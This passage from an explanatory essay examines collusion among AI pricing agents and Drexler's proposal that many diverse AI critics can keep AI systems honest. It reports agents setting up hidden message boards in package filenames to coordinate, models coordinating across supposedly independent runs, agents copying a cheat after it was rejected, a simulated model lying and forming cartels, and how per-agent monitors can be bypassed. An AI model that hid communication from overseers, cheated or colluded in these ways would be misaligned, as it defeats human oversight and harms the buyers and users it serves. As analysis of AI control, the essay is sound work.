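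Keppo and colleagues also favour limits on data, which would make it harder for agents to detect rivals' price changes. Their experiment with unequal information supports this only weakly, because it hid all of a rival's past prices, not just nonpublic data. Hiding rivals' prices also made little difference to Schlechtinger and colleagues' learning programs. Such limits can also do harm. Keppo and colleagues cite Bimpikis and colleagues (2024), who showed that limiting what competing firms know about their customers can harm those customers. Rental records reveal both what other landlords charge and what tenants are willing to pay, so limiting access to them would restrict information about customers as well as rivals. A regulator that hid public prices from rivals would also usually hide them from buyers.

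The third proposal is to keep the algorithms in a market varied, which affects both how similar they are and how they learn. Keppo and colleagues cite Gal and Rubinfeld's (2024) argument that merger reviews should consider how similar the firms' algorithms are, and add that the algorithms' objectives may matter at least as much. But it is hard to know which differences help. In their experiments, pairing a large model with a small one barely lowered prices, and when sellers used GPT-5-mini, differences in patience or information brought them closer to the monopoly profit.

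Variety among agents also puts people with weaker ones at a disadvantage. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a week-long market run by Anthropic, in which Claude agents traded goods for 69 employees. Sellers with a stronger model earned more for the same items, and buyers with one paid less. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 with the weaker agent and $65 with the stronger one. People with weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage and rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as others did.

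Two other interventions can work without changing who is in the market. One is for an online platform to steer buyers towards cheaper sellers, which Johnson and colleagues (2023), cited by Keppo and colleagues, found can destabilise collusion. Steering gives sellers more reason to undercut each other, because a seller that does so wins more customers. It requires a platform that controls what buyers see and wants lower prices.

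Firms could also instruct their agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction for two patient GPT-5-mini sellers, the average price dropped from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of what it would earn under ordinary competition, so few firms would choose the instruction voluntarily. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that anyone could verify the instruction. They ran only five markets per condition and never tested it with more than two sellers.

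### The case for many diverse systems

In AI safety, the hope is that using many AI systems will prevent them from colluding against the people who use them. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposes that some systems compete to suggest plans, others criticise the plans, people choose which plan to follow, and further systems carry out and oversee the work. Drexler argues that even systems that are individually untrustworthy and far more capable than people would find it hard to deceive people together if they were numerous and different, had opposing roles and could communicate only through limited channels.

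The argument depends on another of his conditions, that a single defector can ruin the collusion. Suppose each critic has an independent 10% chance of exposing a deceptive answer. The chance that none of them exposes it is 35% with ten critics and 0.5% with fifty. The same arithmetic makes large groups fail in the weakest-link game, but here it makes deception easier to catch.

Adding critics makes a system safer, but adding agents with access to something dangerous can make it less safe if a few colluders are enough to cause harm. Suppose three agents could do serious damage together and each agent has an independent 10% chance of being willing. The chance that a group contains at least three willing agents is below 1% for five agents and about 89% for fifty.

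Drexler's design changes more than the number of agents. Opposing roles tempt agents to break with the group, and restricted communication makes it harder for them to form shared expectations. He also recommends fixed models that make one-off decisions with no memory of earlier ones. This removes the threat of future punishment for a critic that gains by exposing a bad answer. But if critics gain nothing by speaking up, staying silent can become a convention, which large groups of language models are good at maintaining.

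One reply to Drexler is that copies are not diverse. If fifty critics share a blind spot 5% of the time, a deceptive answer gets past all of them at least 5% of the time, and adding fifty more copies does not lower that minimum. Drexler accounts for this by listing similarity among agents as a condition that helps collusion. In practice, it is hard to find agents that differ enough. Baronchelli cites *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study that found that even different language models tend to give similar answers. Vaid's experiments are more encouraging, because Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat that most GPT-5.6-luna agents copied. Adding a single critic like Claude Opus 5.5 would help more than adding many copies of GPT-5.6-luna.

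Another reply is that communication is easy for agents and hard to prevent. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used filenames inside a package manager as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. In separate tests, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were supposed to be independent. Neither case refutes Drexler, since the agents had no opposing roles and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring. But both show that developers cannot assume their limits on communication will hold. This matters because communication greatly weakened the effect of the number of firms in Fonseca and Normann's markets.

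There is also little evidence on how the number of participants affects coordination in large markets and agent deployments. Laboratory markets and pricing simulations rarely include more than ten sellers. The experiments with a thousand or more language-model agents concern conventions that no agent gains by breaking, and many of those populations reached agreement. In public-goods experiments with up to 100 people, larger groups even cooperated more. Drexler's argument is plausible when critics truly differ and are rewarded for exposing one another, but no experiment has tested it with dozens of capable agents under those conditions.

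### Risks that grow with the population

A group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites a warning from Hammond and colleagues (2025) that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". It gives the example of a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. The hackers arranged this coordination, so it was not emergent, but it exposed a weakness in monitoring agents one at a time.

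The Foundation recommends monitors that run a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. This reduces the risk from similarity, because whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor. It does little about imitation unless someone also removes the work the monitor rejects. In Vaid's experiment, the AI reviewer rejected nearly every attempt to cheat, but about a third of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated.

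Developers can reduce imitation by limiting how much of one another's work agents see. In Hu and colleagues' model, for instance, cheating that grows when each agent sees five programs can fade when each sees only two. On joint projects, however, agents that cannot see one another's work are more likely to produce parts that conflict.

Training can change how readily agents coordinate. According to the Foundation, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent helped make them defer to the group in the Hugging Face incident. Training agents to compete also has risks, since it does not guarantee that they will compete on price. After Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and to resist hostile agents, Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. That behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model.

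Baronchelli is concerned with who controls the rules that agents produce together. A person can authorise an agent to make a deal, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals. He cites a warning from Tomašev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind that a "sandbox economy" of trading agents is on course to arise by accident and spill over into the human economy. Separating the two economies would contain the damage from a bad outcome but would not change any of the channels inside the agents' economy.

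Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would rather divide powers among several institutions, as markets do, so that someone harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can turn to an authority that can correct it. This remedy, which works after the fact, suits harmful conventions better than collusion, because a convention may have no guilty agent to punish and nobody with a reason to break it.

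De Marzo and colleagues' formula implies that a platform controlling about a quarter of all agents could correct a bad convention, or impose one that serves its own interests, unless the other agents follow the majority very strongly. An authority would need to test large populations, because small ones can settle on different conventions from large ones.
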